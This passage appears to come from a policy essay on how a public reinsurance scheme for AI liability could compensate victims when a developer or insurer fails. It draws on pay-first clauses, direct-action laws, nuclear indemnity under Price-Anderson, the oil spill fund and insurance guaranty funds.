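In *The Fanti and The Padre Island*, which the House of Lords decided in 1990, cargo owners with claims against two insolvent shipowners relied on the 1930 Act to claim from the clubs. The Court of Appeal had ruled for them, reasoning that the clause became futile once the right passed to the claimants, since nobody can sensibly be required to pay themselves. The House of Lords disagreed because a shipowner had no right to reimbursement until it had paid. These shipowners had paid nothing, so there was no such right for the Act to transfer. The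 cargo owners could collect nothing from the clubs because the shipowners were insolvent, the situation the 1930 Act was meant to deal with.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith had warned that any liability insurer could use such a clause to "drive a coach and horses through the Act". In the House of Lords, Lord Goff expected market forces to prevent this. The Lords also took comfort from the clubs' assurance that they did not use the clause against people claiming for death or injury. The Law Commissions were less confident in market forces. One person who responded to their consultation had seen an insurer try to rely on such a clause in an injury case.

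The 2010 Act made pay-first clauses ineffective against victims, except in marine insurance, where they still defeat claims for anything other than death or injury. The clubs' supporters had warned that a full ban might drive the clubs abroad, and international negotiations on marine liability were under way.

The exception still matters. In February 2019 the ship *Solomon Trader* ran aground in the Solomon Islands. An arbitration tribunal ordered the company that had chartered it to pay more than $47 million, and the company went into liquidation. Browne Jacobson's *MS Amlin court win sets major precedent on pay first clauses* reports that the company's policy with MS Amlin required it to have "first discharged" any liability. In *Amlin v King Trader* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the clause. According to the law firm CMS, the court rejected arguments that the clause contradicted the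 rest of the policy and that it was too onerous to bind the company without special notice.

A public AI scheme that copied the marine exception would protect people injured by a model, but not a hospital or bank that lost money. If a defective model disrupts thousands of businesses at once, most of the losses could be purely financial.

### Direct action in Wisconsin and Louisiana

Most American states make victims win a judgment against the policyholder before they can pursue the insurer, but Wisconsin lets them pursue the insurer directly. Under the state's insurance code, a policy that covers negligence makes the insurer itself liable to the victim, up to the policy limit, even before anyone has established that the policyholder is liable. The state's Supreme Court held in 2011 that the rule applies to injuries in Wisconsin wherever the insurer issued the policy. An AI developer could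 not avoid a similar law by buying its policy in another state.

A separate Wisconsin rule, closer to the problem of breach, bars insurers that cover aircraft liability from excluding an accident because the operator was violating air regulations. The regulator can still punish the operator, but people on the ground do not lose the insurance money because a pilot broke a safety rule. An equivalent rule for AI would bar insurers from excluding a loss because the developer violated its safety conditions.

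Louisiana long allowed victims to sue the insurer and the policyholder together, but the state largely ended this in 2024. Victims now have no direct claim against the insurer unless one of seven circumstances applies, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 275 (HB 337)* (2024). The legislature also repealed a statement that liability policies exist for the benefit of injured people. Courts generally may not tell juries that a defendant is insured.

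The restriction would make little difference to the victims of a bankrupt developer, because the policyholder's bankruptcy and insolvency are two of the seven circumstances in which a victim can sue the insurer directly. Another is the insurer's denial of cover, although the victim can then sue only to establish whether cover exists. That would at least let victims argue about a missed re-test themselves, instead of relying on a developer that may have lost interest in the dispute.

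But a victim who can claim directly against the insurer may still face the insurer's defences. Louisiana's *RS 22:1269* lets the insurer raise against the victim any lawful defence it could have raised against the policyholder. A Louisiana victim can claim against the insurer more easily than most Americans can, but may still lose because of the policyholder's breach.

### Oil pollution and wilful misconduct

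The 1969 international convention on civil liability for oil pollution, revised by a 1992 protocol, gives victims a stronger right. It requires the owners of larger oil tankers to carry insurance and lets people who suffer pollution damage sue the insurer directly. The insurer can rely on the convention's limits on liability and on the defences the shipowner would have had against the victim, such as that an act of war caused the spill. It cannot use defences that come from its own contract with the shipowner, such as an unpaid premium, a false statement in the application or a pay-first clause.

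The one important exception is that the insurer does not have to pay if the damage resulted from the shipowner's own wilful misconduct, which broadly means doing something one knows to be wrong, or not caring whether it is. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing, partly because of moral hazard. Because the misconduct must be the shipowner's own, victims can still claim if a crew member was careless or even reckless, unless the misconduct can be attributed to the company's senior management.

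If this defence applied to AI, the insurer would have to pay when an engineer forgot the required re-test, but might not have to when the chief executive knew about the requirement and ordered the release anyway. The victims would be equally innocent in both cases, but their compensation could depend on evidence of what the executives knew. This is less of a problem in oil pollution law because a separate international fund, financed by companies that receive oil, can pay victims when the shipowner and its insurer do not. If the public layer is the last source of money for AI victims, they would have no similar fund to turn to.

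Moral hazard is still a valid concern, but the state can address it through recourse against the developer and, if the statute allows, the executives responsible.

### Why victims cannot usually reach a reinsurer

If the state's contract is with the developer's insurer, neither the developer nor the victims have a contract with the state, which puts victims one step further from the money. The UK Parliament expressly excluded reinsurance from the 2010 Act. Most people the Law Commissions consulted wanted it excluded, because reinsurance arrangements are complex and it can be hard to match a claim to the right contract. This would be less of a problem for a public layer of AI reinsurance with a handful of developers and one reinsurer.

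Without a special rule, a reinsurer owes its money to the insurer. If the insurer is insolvent, the money goes into its estate, which repeats the injustice of 1928 in reinsurance. American law also had a pay-first problem. In *Fidelity & Deposit Co. v. Pink* (1937), the US Supreme Court held that a reinsurer owed nothing to an insolvent insurer that had not paid its claims. States responded by pressing insurers to use contracts that oblige the reinsurer to pay in full despite the insolvency. These contracts bring the money into the estate but do not reserve it for the victims whose losses gave rise to the payment.

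Direct-action statutes offer victims little help against a reinsurer. A Wisconsin court once treated part of a reinsurance agreement as liability insurance, according to a note in Justia's edition of the state's statute (2023), but that part covered the insurer's own wrongful failure to settle a claim, not the policyholder's accident.

One solution is a cut-through clause, a term in the reinsurance contract that lets someone other than the insurer claim from the reinsurer, usually when the insurer is insolvent. The Law Commissions thought that the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 might make these clauses enforceable in England, but their example was a claim by the policyholder. If the policyholder is a bankrupt developer, the money could go into the developer's estate, where other creditors would want a share. A clause for AI would therefore have to give victims the right to claim.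 It would also have to waive the reinsurer's defences against the insurer, which the Act would otherwise let it use against the victims.

The other solution is to pay the insurer on condition that it passes the money to victims. The insurer holds the state's money in a separate account, and a statute bars the insurer's other creditors from claiming it. The insurer's claims staff would already know the cases, whereas a state that paid thousands of victims directly would have to examine their claims itself. But a failed insurer may no longer have enough staff, so a scheme could use separate accounts in normal times and let victims claim from the state if the insurer fails.

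### When the developer and its insurer both fail

Suppose the private insurer, instead of the developer, holds the contract with the state in the $50 billion disaster. The insurer's policy covers the first $0.5 billion of the loss and the top $30 billion, and the state reinsures the top $30 billion. The industry pool pays the $19.5 billion in between. The developer is bankrupt. Its secured lenders take the $10 billion raised by selling its assets, but they have no charge over its insurance. The insurer has $2 billion of its own and owes $9.5 billion to other policyholders, who rank equally with the AI victims.

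Under British law, the developer's rights against the insurer would pass to the victims. They would have to prove that the developer was liable and that the policy covered the loss. The missed re-test could defeat their claim if the insurer had copied the state's condition into its own policy. A reinsurer normally owes nothing when the insurer owes nothing, so the claim would fail even if the state, as reinsurer, had promised never to rely on the breach. A public scheme therefore has to control the terms of the insurer's policy as well as those of the reinsurance.

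If the victims get past this obstacle, the insurer owes them $30.5 billion out of total debts of $40 billion. How much they receive depends on the state, as the table shows in billions of dollars.

| What the state does | Victims receive from the insurer and the state | Victims receive in total, with the pool | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay because of the breach | 1.5 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
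| Pays $30 billion into the insurer's estate | 24.4 | 43.9 | 6.1 |
| Pays the victims directly, or through a protected account | 30.1 | 49.6 | 0.4 |

If the state refuses to pay, the insurer's $2 billion covers five cents of each dollar it owes. If the state pays into the insurer's estate, the insurer has $32 billion and can pay everyone 80 cents on the dollar. Its other policyholders then receive $7.6 billion, compared with $1.9 billion if the state's money goes only to the victims. In effect, $5.7 billion of public money meant for people harmed by AI would go to people with unrelated claims. If the state's money goes only to the victims, they are still owed $0.4 billion from the insurer's own layer, which a fund that pays claims in place of insolvent insurers might cover.

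In each of the two cases where the state pays, it spends $30 billion and recovers nothing from the developer, because the secured lenders have taken everything. A cut-through clause protects victims if both companies become insolvent. To protect taxpayers, the state's claim must rank ahead of the lenders' claims, or there must be enough premiums and inspections before the accident.

### Defences that a public reinsurer could keep

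A public reinsurer can dispute whether the developer was legally liable, whether the model caused the loss and how large the damages are. It can reduce a payment if the claimant was partly at fault, or refuse one if another source has already compensated the claimant. The developer could have raised the same arguments in an ordinary lawsuit, so the victim loses nothing they were entitled to. The 2010 Act likewise lets an insurer use the defences that the policyholder would have had against the victim.

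The scheme can also refuse claimants who took part in the breach. It could refuse a parent company that pressed the developer to skip the re-test, for example, but still pay a customer who knew nothing about it. The scheme would need a narrow test, such as actual knowledge of the breach and some power to prevent it, because a broad one would encourage the state to search for fault among ordinary business users.

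The developer's missed tests, false statements, late notices and unpaid premiums should affect only what the developer, the insurer and the state owe one another. The state can recover the money from the developer, or from an insurer that failed to carry out agreed checks. It should not deduct the money from the victims' compensation, although the 2010 Act lets a private insurer deduct unpaid premiums.

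A limit on the total payout is harder to classify. The state can hardly promise unlimited money, and a limit does not depend on the developer's conduct, but it can lead to very unequal payments to victims. In *Cox v Bankside* (1995), which arose from heavy losses at the Lloyd's insurance market, the English Court of Appeal held that claimants normally share a limited insurance fund on a first-come, first-served basis. Those who obtain judgments early are paid in full until the money runs out. The Law Commissions kept this rule because they thought a fair statutory alternative would be complex, slow and expensive. According to the National Law Review's *Wisconsin Court of Appeals grapples with the problem posed by multiple claimants*, an appeal court in Wisconsin also refused to make an insurer divide an inadequate sum in proportion to the victims' losses.

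If claims on a $30 billion public layer reached $60 billion, paying them first come, first served could cover half of the losses in full and leave the other half with nothing. Large companies with lawyers on staff would probably be among the first paid. Proportional payment would give everyone 50 cents on the dollar, but the state would have to hold back some of the money until it knew roughly how many claims were coming. In the meantime, it could make partial payments, starting with people who need medical care.

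## Nuclear indemnity since 1957 and the oil spill fund since 1990

Since 1957 the United States has had a system for paying the victims of nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The Act is the closest working model for public reinsurance of AI, and several writers have proposed copying it. When Congress passed it, it worried that companies would not go into nuclear power if one accident could ruin them, and that a ruined company could not compensate the people it had injured.

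The Act treats commercial power plants differently from the contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. When a contractor is at fault, the government pays the victims, even after gross negligence, and fines the contractor for the breach. American oil spill law, which Congress rewrote in 1990, instead punishes a polluter whose breach caused the spill by removing the legal limit on what it owes.

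### The layers for power plants

In 1957 a large plant carried $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with charges that reactor operators pay only if an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the current figures. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 percent. The two layers total about $16.3 billion.

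The second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full, because operators owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry.

The operator's liability ends where the second layer does. Above that point, the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not say where the money would come from, so the top layer for large reactors has no fixed sum. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Act would limit liability for a similar American accident to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide about the other $42 billion or more.

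The government still indemnifies small reactors up to a fixed limit. A plant built from six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of private insurance and would pay nothing into the industry layer. The government would cover damages above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate, so the government cannot punish a careless operator by withdrawing it and relies on its regulatory powers instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 14 notices with proposed fines, totaling only $188,000. The threat of a shutdown is far more serious. In 1987 the Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for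 about two years.

### The waiver of defences and Three Mile Island

Since 1966, operators have had to give up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a release that causes substantial damage outside the site. Victims then do not have to prove fault, and the operator cannot defend itself by citing their carelessness or a short time limit for lawsuits. The operator can still defend itself against a claimant who caused the accident deliberately.

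Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injury. In an AI case, this could be harder than proving fault. A bank that lost money during a model failure might spend years arguing over whether the model or its own software caused the loss, and a waiver of fault would not shorten that argument.

Nobody has yet tested the waiver. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that it was not an extraordinary occurrence. According to the Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent, and reimbursed more than 600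 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover that the plant had in 1979.

The accident also involved a breach much like a skipped re-test. In 1984 the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to a charge of using inaccurate leak tests before the accident. It paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million towards emergency planning. The insurers' obligations to the public continued.

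### Indemnity for the Energy Department's contractors

The Department of Energy owns weapons plants, laboratories and waste sites, and private companies and universities run most of them. The department indemnifies these contractors, promising to pay the damages they owe to the public after a nuclear accident. The limit has been $16.6 billion per accident since 2023. The contractors pay no premium, and the department can commit itself to pay before Congress appropriates the money.

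The Department of Energy's report to Congress, *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), states that the indemnity covers gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The cover extends to anyone who might be liable, including companies that have no contract with the department. If a badly maintained airliner crashed into a government reactor, the airline would be covered. Victims therefore do not have to work out which company was to blame before someone pays them. The exceptions are narrow: acts of war, workers' compensation claims, and some property at the accident site.

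The department has made several large payments. It settled claims over its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, for about $78 million. Landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado received $375 million for the effect of plutonium releases on their property values. In 2019 a subcontractor accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington. The accident displaced more than 200 researchers and staff and cost about $150 million.

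According to the department, its payments since 1998 have totaled less than private insurance would have cost, if anyone had offered it. This is weak evidence that the arrangement is cheap, because the $16.6 billion is meant for catastrophes and none occurred in that period.

### Why Congress chose fines over recourse

Congress considered recourse against contractors several times and rejected it each time. Brown (2021) traces the debate in detail in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. He wrote for a group of contractors and thinks the system has worked well, but his record of the votes is useful even to readers who disagree.

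In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe, who represented several environmental groups, told a House committee that the government should compensate the public in full and then sue any contractor whose negligence caused the accident. British motor insurers have a similar right against drivers. Senator Howard Metzenbaum proposed a narrower version of Kehoe's idea, limited to gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

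The contractors objected that courts could not reliably tell gross negligence from ordinary negligence, and that every accident would therefore lead to a lawsuit over the difference. They also threatened to stop working for the department. The department had first said it would not object to recourse for the worst conduct, but it changed its position within months. In 1987 the Energy Secretary warned that he would recommend a presidential veto if the bill included recourse or severe fines.

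In July 1987 the House rejected a combined proposal for fines and recourse by 226 votes to 193. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 41 to set aside Metzenbaum's proposal, even though another senator had already amended it to limit the government's recovery to the contractor's fee. The same day, the Senate voted 94 to 0 for civil penalties of up to $100,000 a day. Recourse returned in 2001 in a still weaker form, limited to intentional misconduct by managers and to the profit on the contract. Congress dropped that version in 2005.

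The contractors' first objection would be weaker against an AI scheme with precise conditions, because it is usually easier to establish whether a developer ran a required re-test than whether it was grossly negligent. Their threat to leave is harder to answer. Congress gave up even a recourse claim capped at the contractor's fee, and a government that depended on a few AI developers might do the same.

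The department's report quotes a clause that offered a compromise, taken from another federal indemnity, used for unusually hazardous defence work. If a contractor's principal officials commit wilful misconduct, the contractor loses its protection against the government's claims and against damage to its own property. The quoted wording does not withdraw cover for claims by injured third parties.

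### How large the fines are

The 1988 amendments let the Department of Energy fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, whether or not an accident follows. Employees who break the rules knowingly and wilfully can face criminal fines and prison, according to the department's *10 C.F.R. Subpart G*. An employee cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or the state, so the threat of prison remains even when all financial losses are covered.

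The fines have been small. The Department of Energy imposed seven penalties totalling $440,000 in the second year of its enforcement programme, nine years after Congress authorised the fines. In 2006 it fined six contractors a total of about $2.6 million, one of the higher yearly figures.

Some of the most important contractors paid no fines. Congress had exempted seven named contractors, which ran nine laboratories. In 1998 the Department of Energy had to waive about a third of the $1.2 million in fines it assessed because of exemptions for nonprofits. Congress ended the named exemptions in 2005, but it capped a nonprofit's fines at the fees it earned in a year.

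More recently, fines for breaches of nuclear safety have been rare. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2020 Enforcement Activities Overview* (2020) describes a single notice that year, for 13 violations involving controls against an accidental build-up of nuclear material at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. The department imposed no fine, partly because it had already withheld about $800,000 of the contractor's fee.

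The Department of Energy issued two warning letters over nuclear safety in the 2025 fiscal year and again imposed no nuclear safety fines, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025). One letter concerned an employee at the Savannah River site who knowingly added chemicals to a tank without following a safety procedure. The only two civil penalties that year, of $59,000 and $29,500, were for injuries to workers. The department also withheld $402,570 in fees from another contractor, largely because it was dissatisfied, as a customer, with the service. A government that buys a lot of AI could withhold fees in the same way, though this would have little effect on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

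### Does full cover make contractors careless?

In the 1980s debates, five members of the House Energy Committee called it "bad policy" to protect a company from the cost of its own gross negligence. Their worry was moral hazard. If a contractor no longer pays for accidents, only fines, lost fees or the fear of prison can deter it from negligence.

In its 2023 report, the department argues the opposite, that the indemnity "enhances, rather than detracts from" contractors' motivation to work safely. It reasons that every indemnified contractor is automatically subject to its safety rules and penalties, and that without cover the most competent companies would refuse the work, leaving it to worse ones that might have too few assets to pay damages.

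The second half of that argument is plausible. If the contractor could not pay damages itself, withdrawing the indemnity would leave victims worse off and might not improve safety. The first half depends on how well the department enforces its rules, and its own inspectors give reason for doubt. In 2025 they reported that inadequate quality assurance programmes were "systemically reducing" the department's ability to ensure that nuclear operations met safety requirements.

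Rocky Flats is the hardest case for defenders of the indemnity. Rockwell, which ran the plant until 1989, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes there and paid an $18.5 million fine. The government later paid the $375 million settlement with the landowners, about twenty times the fine. The indemnity can therefore cover a contractor that has pleaded guilty to crimes at the plant it ran. But the case cannot show that indemnity combined with penalties fails, because the criminal charges and the landowners' claims were about different conduct, and Rockwell left before the department began to fine contractors under the 1988 law.

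None of this measures the effect of indemnity. Since 1988 the department has had to indemnify every contractor whose work carries a nuclear risk, which leaves no contractors without indemnity to compare them with.

### The oil spill fund

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. People who suffer losses from a spill normally claim from the polluter first. If the polluter refuses, or has not settled within 90 days, they can claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which then takes over their rights against the polluter. The fund does not pay claimants for damage they caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

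This is ordinary recourse, but the Act also limits what most polluters owe. In 2010 the operator of an offshore well had to pay the full cost of the clean-up but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income. If a polluter entitled to the limit paid more, it could ask the fund to reimburse the excess.

The polluter loses this limit if gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill, or if the proximate cause (roughly, a sufficiently direct cause) was a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. Breaches by employees and contractors also count. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that hired an outside laboratory to run a re-test could not keep its limit by blaming the laboratory for failing to run it. The polluter also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or refuses reasonable cooperation with the clean-up.

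The oil industry finances much of the fund. Its main source of income was a tax of 9 cents a barrel, which expired at the end of 2025, according to KPMG's *Oil spill tax imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026). The fund also receives fines, interest and money recovered from polluters, and the government expected it to hold about $9.7 billion by late 2024. An AI fund would need reserves too, or a source of income that does not depend on Congress renewing it.

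### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil for 87 days. The $75 million limit was a small fraction of the losses. The fund could not have covered the rest, because it could then spend no more than $1 billion on one incident.

BP did not use the $75 million limit. In May 2010 it told the government that it would pay all legitimate claims above that amount and would not ask the fund to reimburse it. In June, under heavy pressure from the White House, it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. It formally waived the limit in court that October, while denying gross negligence.

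BP might well have lost the argument. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that BP and, in some cases, its contractors had violated offshore safety regulations. But to remove the limit, the government or the claimants would also have had to prove that a violation caused the spill. Fishermen and hotel owners could have waited years for a ruling. The judge did not rule on BP's negligence until September 2014.

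BP and the other responsible companies eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). They paid the costs directly, so the spill did not exhaust the fund. The Service warns that a comparable spill by other companies could turn out differently. BP was rich enough to pay and wanted to keep drilling in American waters. A smaller company might have insisted on its liability limit or gone bankrupt.

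The 2014 ruling that BP had been grossly negligent raised the maximum for a separate fine under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. The court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for this purpose, so the maximum fine rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion, payable over many years. Part of that money still goes into the oil spill fund, at $76 million a year through 2031 according to the Congressional Research Service. Fines can therefore be large enough to matter to a very large company if the law ties them to the amount of harm.

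### Fines and lost limits in the running example

If the developer in the $50 billion disaster had the same kind of cover as an Energy Department contractor, the state would pay its $30 billion, have no recourse, and fine the developer $10 million for the missed re-test, a high fine by the department's standards. In the second case, the state would have recourse, as the oil spill fund does, but only up to $1 billion unless a breach caused the disaster. The table compares the results in billions of dollars, on the same assumptions as before.

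| Treatment of the developer | Victims receive | Net cost to the state | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity and a $10 million fine | 50 | 29.99 | 24.99 |
| Recourse, with the $1 billion limit intact | 50 | 29 | 24 |
| Limit lost; state recovers the value of the operating firm | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Limit lost; state breaks up the firm | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The victims are paid in full in each case. Losing the limit costs the owners $24 billion more than they would have paid with it intact, which is about 2,400 times the fine. For a company as wealthy as BP, however, the difference could be the entire loss.

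One advantage of a fine is that the state can impose it before anyone is hurt. The re-test would have cost $200 million, so a fine deters the developer only if the expected fine is higher than that. If inspectors catch half of all missed tests, the fine has to exceed $400 million. A fine of $100,000 a day, the maximum Congress set for nuclear contractors in 1988, would take 2,000 days to reach even $200 million.

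The threat of losing the limit is also too weak, because it applies only if the breach caused the disaster. Like full recourse, it makes the re-test worth at most $125 million to the owners, who would save $200 million by skipping it.

The calculation changes if any breach removes the limit, whatever caused the disaster. Suppose the re-test would cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Owners who skip the test face a 1 percent chance of losing $25 billion, or $250 million on average. Owners who run it face a 0.5 percent chance of paying $1 billion, or $5 million on average. The difference of $245 million is more than the test costs, so they would run it. But owners could lose their entire company under this rule after a disaster that the re-test would not have prevented.

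Alternatively, the state could keep the causation requirement and add a fine that only needs to make up the missing $75 million. If inspectors catch half of all missed tests, the fine would have to be just over $150 million.

A liability limit also causes a problem when the developer follows every rule, because owners who can lose at most $1 billion have little reason to pay for precautions that no regulation requires. This problem matters more for AI than for oil drilling, where regulators have had decades to learn which precautions to demand.

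## Guaranty funds since 1969: other firms pay when one fails

If the state pays its $30 billion and then breaks up the bankrupt developer, it recovers $10 billion and loses the other $20 billion. American insurance law charges shortfalls like this to the failed firm's competitors. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the other insurers in its state pay its claims, up to a limit, through a guaranty fund. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau and the charges on American reactor operators also spread losses across an industry, but a 2025 proposal to make frontier developers cover one another's unpaid damages is modeled on guaranty funds.

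In the late 1960s Congress considered a federal fund for the customers of failed insurers, similar to the one that protects bank deposits. State regulators and insurers objected to federal regulation and wrote their own model law for state funds. At least 47 states had enacted some form of it by 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Guaranty Funds*. The state funds have paid about $30 billion since 1976, as much as the public layer in the running example would pay after a single disaster. That total, from the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF), which represents the state funds, covers roughly 600 failures.

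### From insolvency to surcharge

When a court in an insurer's home state declares it insolvent and orders its liquidation, the guaranty fund in each state where the insurer did business takes over the claims connected with that state's residents. Under NCOIL's *Post-Assessment Property and Liability Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2026), a draft from an organisation of state legislators, the fund pays workers' compensation claims in full and most other claims up to $300,000. All claims over one person's injury or death count as a single claim, however many relatives bring them. Claimants must first use up any other insurance that covers the same loss.

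NCIGF's *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025) lists a limit of $300,000 for most states, $100,000 for Tennessee, $1 million for New York and $5 million for Michigan.

Most funds have no reserves for these payments, so they charge the surviving insurers afterwards, usually in proportion to the premiums each collected in the state the previous year. The charge has a yearly limit, most often 2 percent of those premiums, so an insurer that collected $500 million would pay at most $10 million a year. If the charges do not raise enough, under the model law, the fund pays part of what it owes and the rest when more money comes in. An insurer that refuses to pay its share can lose its licence.

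Insurers can pass on much of what they pay into a guaranty fund. Some states let them raise premiums or add a surcharge to customers' bills. Others let them subtract the payment from their state taxes, often 20 percent of it a year, which moves the cost to taxpayers.

The fund also claims against the failed insurer's remaining assets, with the same rank the claimants would have had. A public AI layer would need to do the same against a bankrupt developer. But this rank does not guarantee much money. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that liquidators hand over only about 33 cents for each dollar of the insurer's pre-failure assets. Liquidation often takes more than a decade.

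Guaranty funds protect claimants from the insurer's failure, but not necessarily from a breach by the policyholder. The model law gives the fund the failed insurer's rights as well as its duties, so if a missed re-test would have let the insurer reject a claim, the fund could presumably reject it too. Misconduct by the insurer's own managers does not count against claimants, although companies in the same group as the insurer cannot claim.

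### Recovering payments from wealthy policyholders

A guaranty fund may pay damages that a rich policyholder could have paid itself. The model law offers states two ways to deal with this. In the first, the fund pays the victim and then recovers the money from any policyholder worth more than $25 million. In the second, the fund rejects the victim's claim and leaves the victim to collect from the wealthy policyholder, unless that policyholder is bankrupt.

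The first approach suits AI better. The model law measures a policyholder's wealth on 31 December of the year before its insurer failed. A developer could be worth billions on that date, cause a disaster in February and be unable to pay by March. Under the second approach, its victims might get nothing from the fund until the developer entered bankruptcy. About ten states reject at least some victims' claims because of the policyholder's wealth, according to NCIGF's summary. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no wealth rule.

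The 2026 draft of the model law would let a fund pay victims of a wealthy policyholder even in states that chose the second approach. The fund would then recover the payment, its expenses and its legal fees from the policyholder. British motor insurers have the same recourse, but wealthy policyholders can usually afford to repay.

### Cover that falls outside the funds

Guaranty funds generally protect only the customers of state-licensed insurers. They usually do not protect customers of surplus lines insurers, which specialise in risks that licensed insurers turn down, or of captives, which are owned by the companies they insure. Since many licensed insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from their policies, developers may well buy cover from surplus lines insurers or set up captives. If such an insurer failed, the victims would probably have no guaranty fund to claim from.

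Even with a licensed insurer, the limits could leave large losses unpaid. In the running example, when both the developer and its insurer failed, victims were still short $400 million after the state paid them directly. If 10,000 people were each short $40,000, a fund with a limit of $300,000 per claimant could pay them all. If 100 businesses were each short $4 million, the same fund would pay only $30 million of the $400 million.

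The limit could be far lower when an AI model breaks into other companies' systems. The 2026 draft caps payments under a cyber insurance policy at $300,000 per event, regardless of how many people claim, so thousands of companies could share less than the cost of repairing one company's network. Kentucky already has a similar limit of $500,000.

When an insurer fails, gaps in guaranty fund protection can also delay payment from the layers above it, because the insurers of those layers can dispute whether the layer below has been used up (PropertyCasualty360, *Guaranty fund limitations and their impact on commercial umbrella and excess liability*, 2026). If the insurer of the first $500 million fails and a guaranty fund pays only $50 million, the industry pool might argue that it owes nothing until someone pays the other $450 million. A statute could prevent this by making the pool and the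 state pay once losses pass a set amount, whether or not the layer below has paid.

The model law also excludes insurance that a government provides or guarantees. If a court decided that public reinsurance guaranteed the developer's policy, the public scheme could accidentally remove victims' protection against the private insurer's failure.

### Collecting the money in advance

New York has had a fund since 1947 that instead collects money from insurers before any of them fail, and charges them again when its balance drops below $150 million. According to NCIGF, New Jersey and Pennsylvania do something similar for workers' compensation. An insurer that fails has therefore already helped pay for its own failure, whereas a fund that charges only the surviving insurers gets nothing from the failed one except a claim on its remaining assets.

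Charging insurers after a failure also gives the survivors a reason to shrink. Abramson and colleagues studied 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016, comparing how each survivor behaved in states where the failed company had and had not operated. In states that charge afterwards, survivors' premiums fell by 9.6 percent relative to the comparison states once the other company was visibly in trouble, and by 15.3 percent after it failed. Some survivors left those states altogether. The researchers found no significant change in New York.

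The formula partly explains this. An insurer with a smaller market share owes less, and one that collects less in premiums has a lower yearly limit on its charges and can pay later. Caution after storms, when many home insurers fail, doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern, because Abramson and colleagues also found it after failures with other causes, such as accounting errors. The New York result is less certain because it comes from one state. A very large failure would drain New York's fund and trigger new charges, so even with advance funding, insurers would still have an incentive to shrink in a catastrophe.

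An AI scheme that based charges on current revenue or computing power could have a similar effect. A developer that saw a rival in trouble might postpone a training run or shift revenue to a partner company. Lawmakers could make this harder by basing each developer's share on its revenue or computing power over several earlier years.

### Do guaranty funds encourage risk?

Customers have less reason to avoid a reckless insurer if someone else will pay when it fails. The insurer can then take more risk without losing business, which is a form of moral hazard.

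Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, tested this by comparing how risky insurers' investments were before and after states adopted their funds, which they did on different dates between 1969 and 1982. They found that risk increased after adoption, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. The different dates help to separate the effect of the funds from other changes in the economy. This is difficult in research on bank deposit insurance, as their working paper, *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (1996), points out.

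The difference between stock insurers and mutuals makes sense given who owns them. A stock insurer's shareholders keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds and can lose only what they invested if it fails. A mutual's owners are also its customers, so they have more to lose if it fails, especially if their claims exceed the fund's limit. A mutual of AI developers might be more cautious for the same reason, although developers competing for customers are not much like ordinary policyholders.

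An insurer short of cash can sell more policies and spend the premiums before the claims come due. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) examined 135 insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. More than 35 percent of them had increased their premium income by over half, after inflation, during a two-year period before they failed. The proportion was less than half as high among solvent insurers of similar size. The fast-growing insurers that failed also moved into types of insurance where claims arrive late, which rose from 31 to 70 percent of their premiums.

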